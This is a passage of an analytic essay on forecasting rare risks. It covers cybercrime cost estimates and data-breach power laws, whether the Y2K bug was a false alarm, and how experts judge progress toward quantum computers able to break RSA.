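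Lukosiute and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by starting from surveys that ask large samples of people or businesses what they lost. They scaled up an American survey of individuals and a British survey of businesses, added worldwide spending on security, and estimated a global cost of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They left out stolen trade secrets and damaged reputations, and they assumed that the rest of the world resembles two rich countries. Their estimate is still the best starting figure because anyone can check how they got it. The Cybersecurity Ventures figure is more than ten times the top of their interval.

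Cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, as much as fifty NotPetya attacks, and most of that money is lost to frauds and break-ins too small to make the news. A small company that wants to know what is likely to hurt it should first find out how often these happen to similar companies, and only then consider worms like NotPetya.

### Whether breaches are getting worse

Data breaches are the one kind of attack with thousands of recorded cases, but it is still difficult to tell from them whether the danger is growing, because breach sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that a few enormous cases account for much of the total. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 events between 2000 and 2008 and found that the sizes of breaches above about 70,000 records follow a power law with an exponent of 0.7, give or take 0.1. At 0.7, breaches of at least ten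 times a given size are about five times as rare as breaches of at least that size, since 10 to the power of 0.7 is about 5.

When the exponent is below 1, the average breach size tends to keep rising over time, because longer periods include larger extreme breaches. Maillart and Sornette calculated that the total number of stolen records grows roughly as time to the power of 1.4, even if the number of breaches per year stays the same. Doubling the period therefore multiplies the total by about 2.6. Someone watching only the totals could conclude that security was getting worse even though neither the attackers nor the defenders had changed.

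Edwards and colleagues found the same effect in year-to-year comparisons. The security company Symantec had reported that the number of exposed records rose by 493% between 2012 and 2013. After a correction to one large breach, the rise was 282%. Edwards and colleagues simulated thousands of years from a model in which the size and frequency of breaches had no trend, and a rise that large appeared in 17.6% of the year-to-year comparisons. They also found no trend in size or frequency in ten years of real data.

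Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, looked at much the same period and reached the opposite conclusion about size. They agreed that the frequency of large breaches was stable, but estimated that the exponent had fallen from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, which makes giant breaches more common relative to large ones. They included breaches outside the United States and kept only those above 50,000 records, while Edwards and colleagues mostly modelled breaches of every size. The evidence for the trend was fairly thin. In one of their tests, a change that strong would appear by chance about one time in 25.

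Wheatley and colleagues also estimated that the largest possible breach was about 200 million records, and expected that limit to rise by half in five years. But someone had already stolen data on all 3 billion Yahoo accounts in 2013. Yahoo did not disclose the breach until 2016 or the full number until 2017. The largest breach of the period was therefore missing from both datasets, and more careful statistical analysis could not have corrected for that.

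Changing the reference class settled part of the dispute. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, separated attacks by outside hackers from lost laptops, careless staff and insiders, and found that hacks were becoming more frequent and larger. Edwards and colleagues had looked at malicious breaches separately and found no trend, but only 60% of those breaches were hacks. The 2019 study also had about three more years of data. It predicted that about 0.5 billion records would be stolen in the United States in the second half of 2018, with a 5% chance of more than 7 billion. The actual number was close to 0.5 billion, which is encouraging but is only one test.

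Losses may not grow in proportion to the number of records stolen. Wheatley and colleagues cite research in which the cost of a breach grows as its size to the power of 0.76, and other work that found no rise in costs even as breaches grew. Edwards and colleagues estimated the cost of the same set of predicted breaches over the next three years in two ways. A flat $201 per record gave between $8.9 billion and $179 billion, while a formula in which cost grows more slowly than breach size gave between $3.9 billion and $19.9 billion.

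### Estimating something worse than anything on record

We can use the power law to estimate the chance of an attack larger than any so far. If NotPetya is the only $10 billion event, the record is roughly one in ten years. If the tail exponent is b, events at least ten times as large are 10^b times as rare.

| Tail exponent | A $100 billion event is rarer by a factor of | It comes about once in | Chance per year |
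| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 5 | 50 years | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 100 years | 1% |
| 1.5 | 32 | 316 years | 0.3% |

Two experts who agree about every past attack could therefore give probabilities for the next catastrophe that differ sixfold, and someone who acts only on risks above 1% would get opposite advice from them. The exponent also determines which attacks contribute most to the average yearly loss. At 0.7, a $100 billion attack is five times as rare as a $10 billion one but ten times as costly, so the larger attacks add twice as much to that average. At 1.5, they add only a third as much, and planning for attacks the size of NotPetya would cover most of the risk.

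None of the three exponents is known to be right for worms. The 0.7 comes from data on the number of records stolen, not on dollar losses. If cost grows as the number of records to the power of 0.76, the exponent for cost is 0.7 divided by 0.76, or 0.92, and the $100 billion event is expected about once in 83 years. But researchers fitted the 0.76 to moderate breaches, and worms do a different kind of damage than breaches do.

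Two other assumptions matter at least as much as the exponent. The first is the rate of one event in ten years, which rests on a single event, so the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about once in 400 years to once in two. The second is that damage has no upper limit. Halstead and Righetti think a worm today could do at most about $150 billion of damage. If that is a hard ceiling and the exponent is 0.7, the $100 billion event comes about once in 170 years instead of once in 50, because most of the events that the power law predicts above $100 billion would also exceed $150 billion.

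When no comparable attack has happened, Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough starting estimate. If there were s attacks in the past n years, the estimated chance of an attack next year is (s + 1) / (n + 2). Thirty years without an attack gives 1/32, or about 3%. The rule starts from the assumption that every yearly chance from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

A forecaster can also ask how high the yearly chance of an attack could be before thirty years without one would be surprising. If the yearly chance is p, the probability of thirty years without an attack is (1 − p)^30. This falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%, which is the 95% upper bound. An attack that has not happened in thirty years could therefore still have a chance of nearly one in ten each year.

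Laplace's 3% is a poor guide when anything else is known about the threat, because the rule gives the same answer for an attack that almost happened last year and for one that nobody knows how to carry out. The answer also depends on the starting year. Hackers first blacked out part of a country's grid in 2015, in Ukraine. Counting from then gives about 11 quiet years and an estimate of 1/13, or nearly 8%.

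### The case for trusting the record

In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, Halstead made the sceptics' case that the base rate of damage from cyberattacks "just doesn't seem all that big in the grand scheme of things". NotPetya, possibly the costliest cyberattack ever, cost $10 billion, and Halstead added that very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions. Someone who expects a $100 billion attack soon has to explain why the next few years will be so unlike the last thirty.

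The gap is even wider for power grids. Van der Merwe estimates that a $100 billion attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for about a week. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused. Such an attack would cause about 700 million person-days without power, so the worst attack on record caused about 70,000, equivalent to 280,000 people losing power for six hours.

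Laplace's rule ignores this information. Suppose an attack as bad as the worst so far happens once in ten years. With a tail exponent of 1, an attack 10,000 times as large would happen once in 100,000 years, and even with an exponent of 0.7, it would happen once in about 6,300 years. These figures aren't reliable estimates, since they extend the power law far beyond any data. But both imply an annual probability far below 3%, and the true probability is probably well below 3% too.

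Van der Merwe also has reasons other than the number of past attacks. Attackers would have to damage equipment or sustain a blackout across dozens to hundreds of targets, and van der Merwe found no single technical obstacle whose removal would make this easy. The few states that may already have the capacity have so far had good reason to fear retaliation. Attacks on the grid that cost $10 billion look considerably easier, so the GovAI report supports much less confidence about those.

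Vivid scenarios can distract forecasters from how often attacks have actually happened. *Business Blackout*, published by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, describes a scenario in which hackers cut power to 93 million Americans and cause losses of up to $1 trillion. Insurers need such scenarios to check whether they could pay the claims. But because the attack is hypothetical, adding it to a reference class would not help a forecaster estimate how often such attacks happen.

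### When the record misleads

A base rate describes past attackers and defenders. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told Transformer that people have never used AI systems in this way, "so there isn't a database for it", and that they may feel safer than they are. AI Safety Newsletter's *AI is assisting cyberattacks* argues that AI lets less skilled people launch attacks, which would raise the rate even without new kinds of attack. Halstead accepts that attackers' ability can change the estimate. The 2026 report on worms concludes that damage could rise by billions of dollars a year if AI let many moderately skilled hackers write the most powerful exploits.

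The record also leaves out near misses, which are attacks that could easily have been far worse. WannaCry checked whether a gibberish web address existed and stopped encrypting files if it did. Seven hours into the attack, a researcher registered the address for a small fee. Infections had been doubling every 1.2 hours, and at that rate they would have grown from 230,000 to about 24 million in another eight hours. The spread would probably have slowed as people pulled machines off the network. Even so, Halstead and Righetti think the worst version of either 2017 worm could have done about $100 billion in damage.

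Other near misses never appear in a table of losses. Conficker, an earlier worm, infected millions of computers, but its makers never used it for a major attack because they feared prosecution. NotPetya nearly wiped all of Maersk's data, but one backup survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken the machine offline. Wheatley and colleagues point out that the nuclear industry learns from near misses, which an analysis of costs alone tends to ignore.

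A forecaster can count near misses as fractions of an event. Suppose there was a one in four chance that WannaCry's creators would have left out the check, and that the worm would then have done $100 billion of damage. A quarter of an event in ten years is one every 40 years, which is more frequent than in any row of the tail table. But the forecaster also has to count the ways attacks could have done less damage. NotPetya, for example, might have stayed inside Ukraine. Counting only the ways things could have gone worse will always produce an estimate higher than the historical record.

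Some changes are good evidence that a base rate no longer applies:

- **A step that used to stop most attackers gets easier.** Anthropic's AI model Mythos greatly improved on earlier models at writing exploits, and Anthropic restricted access to it. By September 2026, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), companies were using Chinese models with similar abilities that anyone can run on their own computers and modify.
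- **The number of events jumps by more than chance allows.** Halstead and Righetti counted about one very powerful exploit a year in actual use from 2020 to 2024, and five in 2025. If the true rate were still one a year, five or more would turn up less than once in 250 years. They used an AI model to sort the cases and nobody outside has checked the result, so this is a warning more than a finding. Totals of money or stolen records are much less useful for this test, because one huge case can triple them.
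- **Attackers lose a reason for restraint.** States that hold back in peacetime may not do so in a war. In July 2026 Iranian hackers shut down a small British power plant for several days, which Washington Free Beacon's *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy* called the most successful known attack of its kind. It did little damage, but thirty years of mostly peacetime data say little about what Iran will try next.
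- **Targets have more to lose.** A company that doubles its number of customers doubles the size of its worst possible breach, even if hackers are no better than before.
- **Defences improve.** Individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands or millions of machines between 1998 and 2005, and then better security made this much harder. Microsoft knew of no Windows 10 user whom WannaCry had infected. A forecaster who had kept using the 2003 rate would have been far too worried.

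Yearly totals will not show a moderate change soon enough to act on it. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that a 20% rise in cybercrime would cost an extra $100 billion a year, and that existing data are too poor to show it.

When one of these signs appears, the old rate is still useful if the forecaster states the adjustment separately. If the forecast is "13% a year, doubled because powerful exploits are easier to get", a sceptic can accept the 13%, dispute the doubling, and say how many new exploits would justify it.

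## Allow for harm that was prevented: the Y2K bug

A base rate includes only harm that happened, so a danger that people removed in time looks the same in the record as one that never existed. The Y2K bug is the best-known case. According to The Conversation, people who deny climate change or oppose vaccines often cite it as proof that experts can't be trusted. But many of the programmers who worked on it consider their work a great success.

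### Two-digit dates and embedded chips

In the 1960s, computer memory was so expensive that programmers stored dates as six digits. The historian Zachary Loeb explains in Newsday (2019) that 22 October 1965 became 102265, and computers treated every year as starting with 19. In 2000, a program calculating the age of someone born in 1965 would subtract 65 from 0 and get −65. Some errors appeared years before 2000. Shops refused credit cards that expired in "00", and a 104-year-old woman received an order to report to kindergarten.

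Programmers could repair this by storing all four digits of the year. Where memory was short, they could make the program read 00 to 50 as 2000 to 2050 and 51 to 99 as 1951 to 1999. Neither repair was difficult. Most of the work was finding every use of a date in millions of lines of code and then checking that the repaired programs still worked together.

Embedded chips, the small processors built into lifts, hospital equipment, pipelines and power stations, caused the most alarm. Their owners often did not know which ones kept track of the date. Nobody could reprogram most of them, so fixing one meant replacing the hardware, and a failure could stop a physical process instead of producing a wrong bill. Stuart Umpleby (2001), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, recalls that people called the search for vulnerable chips "the world's greatest Easter egg hunt". In late 1998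 and early 1999, analysts projected that 2% to 3% of them would fail.

John Quiggin, an economist at the University of Queensland, was one of the few people who publicly called the danger exaggerated before 2000. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he points out that changing a device's battery resets its clock. A machine that needed the right date would therefore fail whenever it lost power, so engineers had good reason not to build one.

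### What people predicted

A Washington users' group rated the possible outcomes of the Y2K bug from 0 to 10. On its scale, reposted in *On This Day Pre-Y2K* (1999), 0 meant "no real impact", 5 was a mild recession and 10 was the collapse of the US government with possible famine. Serious people held views across much of that range.

Gary North, a Christian fundamentalist writer, and Ed Yourdon, co-author of *Time Bomb 2000*, expected something near the top. Larry Seltzer, a sceptic, summarises Yourdon's argument in eWeek's *Some Perspective 5 Years After Y2K* (2005) as saying that because systems depend on each other, their chances of failure add up until widespread failure is inevitable. It is roughly right that the chances add up. If ten systems each have an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 65%, but the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion.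 The argument for collapse therefore holds only if each failure brings down other systems, and most important networks have spare capacity or a manual alternative.

In mid-1998 Edward Yardeni, chief economist at Deutsche Bank Securities, put the chance of a severe global recession at 70%, according to American Banker (1998). Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate's committee on the problem, said that June that he didn't know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession, as FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* (1999) records. John Koskinen, who ran the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, later said the consensus among economists had been that the bug would change American GDP by only 0.2% or 0.3%, according to Everything Zoomer's *U.S. expert nixes Y2K recession* (2006).

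As American repairs advanced, worry shifted to countries and firms that seemed unprepared. In *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (February 1999), the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem warned that the biggest impact might come abroad and said that half of small and medium-sized businesses had yet to address the problem. Paraguay's Y2K coordinator expected so much disruption that the government would have to declare martial law, according to *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse* (2000). In November 1999 Taskforce 2000, a private body connected with Britain's Y2K programme, advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around New Year.

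Quiggin and the Australian journalist Stuart Fist expected very little to happen anywhere. Australia's Treasury was also fairly calm. According to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, it thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of confidence and was puzzled that others rated Germany and Japan as high risks.

Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge University, was unusual in giving odds for a full set of outcomes. Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, reports the figures he gave to university staff in July 1998:

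- 5% for serious national disruption, such as a power cut of more than 48 hours.
- 15% for lesser but significant disruption, such as the failure of local utilities in parts of Britain.
- 60% for disruption that reached Britain indirectly, through business failures overseas.
- 20% for no measurable damage to the economy.

He described the 5% as an order of magnitude only, high enough to justify a contingency plan.

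### What people spent and what broke

Nobody knows the total cost. The Conversation gives about $300 billion worldwide, the research company IDC estimated $320 billion, and a Newsweek journalist put it at $500 billion. The US Commerce Department estimated $100 billion for American government and business, and the consultancy Gartner said $150 billion to $225 billion. Some of this money would have been spent on new computers a few years later anyway. Quiggin suspects that Australia's official figure of A$12 billion is too high, because the federal government worked more systematically than most organisations and spent only A$544 million.

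Bennett's committee listed hundreds of problems in its final report, *Y2K Aftermath*, published on 29 February 2000. A fault at a bank delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down. A nuclear plant in Ukraine had to cut its output by 45%, and 8,900 people in Russia's far east lost their heating when a boiler pump failed. The committee could not verify each case or show that the date had caused it. At a conference of Y2K managers that January, Umpleby heard that 80% of failures were insignificant, 16% interrupted a service briefly and 4% caused a significant interruption.

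Some repairs caused new faults. The telephone company Ameritech had to reprint the government pages of Milwaukee's directory because its new Y2K-compliant software had filled them with errors.

### The places that did little

Italy seemed to give the sceptics a natural experiment. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and months before the deadline its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Russia had spent little, and South Korean companies had seemed to be doing nothing. Many small firms and schools everywhere had ignored the bug, and Quiggin reports that they had few problems, if any, when they reopened in January.

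This is good evidence that the repairs were unnecessary only if these places were unprotected and had as much to lose as everyone else. Goodwin (2000), in *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*, found that the £1.6 million critics said Italy had spent was just the running cost of its coordination office and left out billions spent by government departments and companies. When Italy's new coordinator asked the main utilities about their repairs, they told him "It's been fixed". According to Umpleby, multinational companies had been working with Italian utilities for some time without anyone telling the government. The American electronics company Motorola, for example, paid for overtime to support Italian paging and radio networks over New Year.

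Countries that started late could also go straight to the vulnerable equipment, because by 1999 the early starters had published lists of it. The control systems that balance loads in power grids and pipelines had been among the greatest concerns, but only six to eight manufacturers made them.

John Hamre, the US deputy defence secretary, gave two more explanations four days after the date change, in the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000). Many late starters had only postponed the problem by setting their computers' clocks back, for example to 1972, when dates fell on the same weekdays as in 2000. Hamre also conceded that American analysts might have misjudged how much other countries relied on computers, because they had taken American ways of doing business and "extrapolated to the rest of the world". Some countries still ran much of their infrastructure by hand. In Russia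 and Ukraine, engineers operated power stations manually when the automatic systems had date faults.

The unprepared places also had some trouble. The Senate committee lists failures at courthouses in Naples and Venice, and a court system in Bari that erased its 1999 data. In South Korea, hospital registration systems malfunctioned and an apartment building lost its heat and hot water. Thirty-two countries, including Germany and Australia, reported no incidents to the international Y2K centre even though reliable news services had found some. Bennett thought many people abroad were too embarrassed to mention their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

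Quiggin rejects most of these explanations. He argues that it is absurd to say Italy had too few computers to be vulnerable, and that on the standard account, countries that relied on old mainframes should have had the worst trouble. If the danger came from vast numbers of individual devices that each had to be checked, copying someone else's work should not have helped much. And if copying did work, Australia could have waited and copied too.

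The last point is the strongest, but it supports waiting only if others act first. If the United States and Britain had also waited, the latecomers would have had little to copy. The point about individual devices counts heavily against the early warnings about chips. It is weaker for business software, where one supplier's patch could repair thousands of customers' systems. Clock rollbacks also show that some places needed a fix, and that a very cheap one could be enough for a while.

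### The case for "fix on failure"

Quiggin's alternative was "fix on failure", leaving a system alone until it goes wrong and then repairing it. He argued that organisations already handled computer errors this way. Simple programs that shortened the year to save space probably got leap years wrong as well, and staff must have corrected the dates every four years without outsiders noticing. Failures would also be spread over time, because accounting software works with dates months ahead and many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999. He made an exception for critical systems that must respond continuously, such as an aircraft's navigation.

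People who had done the repairs replied that many ordinary business systems were critical too. Bob Hammersley, an IT manager at the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's, told Goodwin that its tills and parts of its supply chain would have stopped working. Anderson had seen a similar problem in the 1980s at a bank whose new accounting software stored two-digit years. Its 180-day deposits would have failed 180 days before the millennium, then its 90-day deposits, and finally its current accounts. The bank had made thousands of changes to the software and could not install a newer version without removing most of them, so the repair took years and was very expensive. The bank could not have relied on fixing the software on failure, because the repair took longer than it could have survived without its accounts.

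In *Y2K aftermath*, Robin Guenier (2000), who ran Taskforce 2000, compares Y2K spending to fire insurance. He argues that people who did nothing were lucky, like a householder whose uninsured house doesn't burn down. The comparison justifies some spending, but not any amount. A householder who pays half the value of the house every year has wasted money whether or not it burns. Guenier half accepts this, writing that "perhaps companies did spend too much". He adds that he knew of no major organisation that scaled its project down as it learned more. They may all have kept finding serious faults, or managers may not have wanted to take the blame for stopping.

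Much of the disagreement about Y2K comes from where each person worked. In *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, Quiggin recalls sitting on the board of a government organisation that mainly wrote reports and had no date-critical systems. It was still advised to check its microwave ovens, which he rightly called overkill. In the comments below his article, a software engineer describes working on systems for pathology laboratories that served millions of patients, where a failure would have delayed urgent tests while samples spoiled and the backlog grew. Hammersley had tills to keep running, and Guenier's examples were Britain's 100 largest companies, which spent an average of £20 million a year each. Quiggin writes that to the owner of a small shop, being told to hire an expert or risk collapse looked like a hoax. Consultants profited from such advice, but sincere engineers could also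 give it if they generalised from the systems they knew.

### What the Senate concluded

The Senate committee judged the effort justified and the spending necessary because, on the evidence available in 1998 and early 1999, the possible consequences of inaction were "too dire to justify a lesser effort". This is a judgement about whether the decision was sensible at the time. It doesn't show that $100 billion was the right amount, and the committee did not compare the cost with an estimate of the harm prevented.

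In 1999 the committee had worried about small businesses that were putting off Y2K work, and it did not conclude afterwards that they had been right to wait. Its final list includes a small trucking firm in Portland that could not open any of its accounts because it had not upgraded its software. Merchants who skipped a free update to their card-payment software charged customers twice.

In March 2000, the President's Council said it had received relatively few reports of failures in small firms, and noted that firms of every size tend not to report problems they fix quickly. In surveys before the date change, over 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, almost all of which the public never noticed. Quiggin infers from this that most small firms had successfully waited for systems to fail and then fixed them. The Council did not make that finding, but his inference is reasonable.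 Many of those firms would still have depended on patches from larger suppliers who had not waited.

### How to judge a warning that people heeded

When people heed a warning and prevent the harm, the result can look like a false alarm. Suppose a forecaster gives a threat a 50% chance of being real. If everyone makes repairs, a real threat would pass quietly 90% of the time, and a false one always would. After a quiet New Year, the probability that the threat was real falls only to 0.45 / 0.95, or 47%. Without repairs, suppose a real threat would pass quietly only 10% of the time. The same quiet New Year would then cut the probability to 9%.

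Better evidence has to come from somewhere other than the outcome. Four questions help to find it:

1. **Did anything fail early?** Gartner had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would come during 1999, yet nobody reported the failure of a critical system that year. Quiggin concluded that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero. Zero is a fair best guess but not a guarantee. If the true average had been 8.6 critical failures in total, three of them due in 1999, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none that year. The calm of 1999 therefore made hundreds of critical failures very unlikely, though not five or six. It was also weaker evidence about chips, since one that reads only the current date gives no warning before midnight.
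2. **Did a comparable group go without protection?** Italy is a poor example because so much of its work was hidden. The Senate committee's list contains another possible comparison. Surveys found computer failures at about 5% of private firms in Britain, which had campaigned hard for repairs, while more than 15% of France's small businesses had malfunctions. That fits the idea that repairs helped, but the surveys covered different kinds of firm and may have counted different things.
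3. **What did tests show?** Tests can reveal what an unrepaired system does when its clock reaches 2000. Testing in the last quarter of 1999 put the failure rate of embedded chips at 0.001%, which is 2,000 to 3,000 times lower than the earlier projection. The Pentagon's tests pointed the other way for large linked systems. It found faults when it tested systems singly, and then more when it tested them together. The one important system that it could not test from end to end, which processed data from reconnaissance satellites, failed for several hours. Officials later said that the repair itself had apparently caused that failure, so it is evidence for testing more than for the original danger.
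4. **What did people find during repairs, and how bad would it have been?** A count of faults is not enough, because a wrong date on a printout and a dead till each count as one.

Anderson's audit of Cambridge University answers the fourth question well. More than a hundred departments and colleges listed their systems, from hospital laboratories to kitchens. Most worked. Many of the faulty ones only needed someone to reset the date in January, and others would print a wrong date that nobody used. Suppliers had already provided patches for expensive equipment, such as medical scanners. The university replaced the few systems it could not patch, including burglar alarms and electronic door locks, but Anderson judged that it could have managed without any of them. For example, if a door system failed, someone could fit an ordinary lock in half an hour.

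Anderson concluded that the university would not have been much worse off if it had done nothing, and that the average small business owner who ignored the bug was acting rationally. He published this on 11 December 1999, so hindsight can't have shaped his conclusions. But the university's safety depended partly on patches from suppliers, and he still thought a big bank might fail.

### Comparing like with like

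The second question is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose two thousand firms face a date fault, only half of them repair their systems, and someone later counts the serious failures.

| Type of system | Repaired firms | Failures | Unrepaired firms | Failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large and full of date calculations | 800 | 16 (2%) | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| Small and simple | 200 | 2 (1%) | 960 | 10 (1%) |
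| All firms | 1,000 | 18 (1.8%) | 1,000 | 18 (1.8%) |

Among firms with large systems, repairs cut the failure rate from 20% to 2%. Without them, the 800 repaired firms in this group would have had about 160 failures instead of 16. Among firms with small systems, repairs made no difference, and the 1% failure rate may be normal for any January. The bottom row makes the repairs look useless because most of the firms that made them had large systems, while most of those that did not had small ones.

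Each repair to a large system lowers its chance of failure by 18 percentage points, so the firms with large systems should make the repair if a failure would cost more than about 5.6 times as much (1 / 0.18). The firms with small systems should not spend money on repairs.

The 20% figure is based on 8 failures among 40 firms, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 36%. Some of the 40 may also have been protected without knowing it, as Italy's government was. If half had received a supplier's patch and failed at the same 2% rate as repaired firms, they would account for about 0.4 failures, leaving 7.6 among the 20 unprotected firms. The failure rate without repairs would then be 38%, and the benefit of repairing would be twice as large as it first appeared.

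The comparison can also overstate how much harm the repairs prevented. Firms that ignore a well-publicised fault may neglect their computers in general, and some of their failures would have happened whatever the date. Comparing how often firms that did and didn't make repairs had failures in earlier years would show how much of the gap existed before the bug took effect.

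## Ask what each expert counts as progress: quantum code-breaking

Programmers knew exactly when the Y2K bug would strike and could test for it by setting a clock forward. Nobody can do either for a CRQC, so forecasters have to judge from the progress they can see, and they disagree about what counts as progress. Gutmann and other sceptics look at the largest number a quantum computer has factored, which has barely grown since 2001. Most of the worried experts look at the hardware's error rates and at estimates of how large a machine the attack would need. Those estimates have fallen from billions of components to tens of thousands.

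### What Shor's algorithm breaks

Shor's algorithm, which the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994, would let a large quantum computer break the two main kinds of public-key encryption. One of them, RSA, relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number in the public key into two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can impersonate the key's owner or read messages meant for them. In RSA-2048, a common size, the number has 2,048 binary digits, or 617 decimal digits.

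The algorithm finds the primes by looking for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, you pick another number, say 7, multiply it by itself repeatedly, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then the same four again, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half that period gives 49, and the numbers on either side are 48 and 50. The largest factor that 48 shares with 15 is 3, and the largest that 50 shares with 15 is 5. At least half of the possible starting numbers work, and if one fails, you pick another.

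An ordinary computer can do all of this easily except find the period, which for a 617-digit number is far too long to step through. A quantum computer can do the multiplications on a vast combination of exponents at once. A final step, the quantum Fourier transform, then turns the repetition into a measurement that reveals the period.

The other main kind of public-key encryption uses elliptic curves. The secret is a number, and the public key is the point you reach by adding a fixed point on the curve to itself that many times. Shor's algorithm can also recover the number from the point. Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys that are equally strong against ordinary computers, so a quantum computer would need less work to break them.

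Shor's algorithm does not break the ciphers that encrypt most of the data once two computers share a key. The best known quantum attack on those ciphers is much weaker. Valsorda estimates that breaking a 128-bit key that way would take about 2^106 operations, and he sees no need to replace such keys. Breaking RSA-2048 with Shor's algorithm would take roughly 2^33 of the most demanding operations.

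### Physical and logical qubits

Quantum computers store data in qubits. A physical qubit is a piece of hardware, such as a tiny superconducting circuit or a single atom, and operations on it sometimes fail. Recent estimates usually assume one error per 1,000 operations. Breaking RSA-2048 takes billions of operations, but at that error rate a calculation has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 without an error and a 0.005% chance of completing 10,000.

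Error correction gets round this by spreading one qubit's worth of data over many physical qubits, which together form a logical qubit, and constantly checking them against each other. If the hardware's error rate is above a certain threshold, extra qubits add errors faster than the checks can remove them. Below the threshold, a larger group makes a more reliable logical qubit, and each increase in size helps more when the error rate is far below the threshold.

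This makes the error rate extremely important. In a standard design called the surface code, a logical qubit is a square patch of 2(d + 1)² physical qubits, where d measures the patch's width. Suppose a patch with d = 3, which has 32 qubits, fails once in 1,000 rounds of checking, while the attack can tolerate only one failure in 10^15 rounds. The failure rate then has to fall by a factor of a trillion. If adding 2 to d cuts the failure rate tenfold, this takes 12 enlargements and 1,568 qubits. If adding 2 to d only halves the failure rate, it takes 40 enlargements and 14,112 qubits. Hardware that improved from the second case to the first would therefore make the whole machine about nine times smaller, even if nobody had factored a larger number.

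Quantum hardware has crossed the error-correction threshold. Google's Willow chip stored data in a logical qubit that survived more than twice as long as its best physical qubit, according to the consultant Marin Ivezic's (2026) review of the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*. But the machines are still small. Gershteyn and Alber (2026) write in *Quantum Horizon* that the best hardware of June 2026 had 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, and that no one had demonstrated more than about 100 logical qubits.

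### Factoring with a home computer, an abacus and a dog

The sceptics' best-known evidence is a humorous paper with a serious argument. In *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer*, Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025) set out to match every quantum factoring record with older technology. By their account, a group at IBM factored 15 in 2001, another team factored 21 in 2012, and an attempt at 35 in 2019 failed. Schneier on Security's *Cheating on Quantum Computing Benchmarks* (2025) contradicts this, giving 35 as the largest number factored legitimately.

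Even the results for 15 and 21 make the machines look more capable than they were. Both experiments used a "compiled" version of Shor's algorithm, which relies on knowing the answer in advance. With 15, for example, someone who knows the factors can start from 4 instead of 7. The remainders are then 4, 1, 4, 1, and two qubits are enough to find the period of 2. For a large number, finding a starting point with a period that short is as hard as factoring the number. Three physicists made the same point in 2013 by using two qubits to "factor" a number with 20,000 digits.

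Researchers have also claimed to factor much larger numbers. In 2024 a Chinese team said it had factored RSA-2048 numbers on a D-Wave machine. Gutmann and Neuhaus found that the two primes in each number were only 2 or 6 apart, which real RSA software would never allow. Primes that close can be found with a square root. If they are 6 apart, as in 187 = 11 × 17, adding 9 gives 196, the square of 14, and the factors are 14 − 3 and 14 + 3. If they are 2 apart, as in 143 = 11 × 13, adding 1 gives 144, the square of 12, and the factors are 12 − 1 and 12 + 1.

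Gutmann and Neuhaus wrote a program that does this on a VIC-20, a home computer from 1981. They ran it on software that imitates the machine, and it factored all ten of the Chinese team's numbers in the equivalent of about 16.5 seconds each on the original hardware. They also factored 15, 21 and 35 with an abacus, and had a dog called Scribble bark three times to give a factor of both 15 and 21.

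Their claim about the record is sound, and very small numbers are also a poor test because random guesses can factor them. A comment in sebgan's (2025) forum thread about the paper describes a joke paper in which Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, "factored" every odd composite number up to 255 on a real quantum computer. The circuits were so noisy that their output was meaningless, and a random number generator did just as well. With 15, the period can only be 1, 2 or 4, so it is easy to guess correctly by chance.

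Gutmann and Neuhaus also proposed a test that could not be faked this way. A third party would multiply two random primes of 64 or 128 binary digits, hand over the product and discard the primes. The experimenters would have to factor ten different products without first simplifying the problem on an ordinary computer. Ordinary computers can easily factor numbers of this size, so passing the test would not threaten anyone's encryption.

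### How large a machine the attack needs

The worried experts instead follow estimates of the machine needed to break RSA-2048. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) collected earlier ones. A 2009 estimate was 6.5 billion physical qubits running for 410 days, and a 2012 estimate was a billion qubits running for about a day. Gidney and Ekerå estimated that their own method would need 20 million qubits and 8 hours. They warned that these were ballpark figures.

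Gidney returned to the problem six years later. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025), Gidney kept the same assumptions about the hardware, including one error per 1,000 operations, and cut the requirement to under a million qubits running for less than a week. The calculation shows where they would go:

- 1,280 logical qubits mostly sit idle, and a denser way of storing them uses 430 physical qubits for each, or 550,400 in total.
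- Another 131 are in active use and need 1,352 physical qubits each, or 177,112.
- The area that does the arithmetic takes up 170,352.

These add up to 897,864, which Gidney rounded up to a million to leave some slack. One run takes about 12 hours, and the attack needs around nine runs on average.

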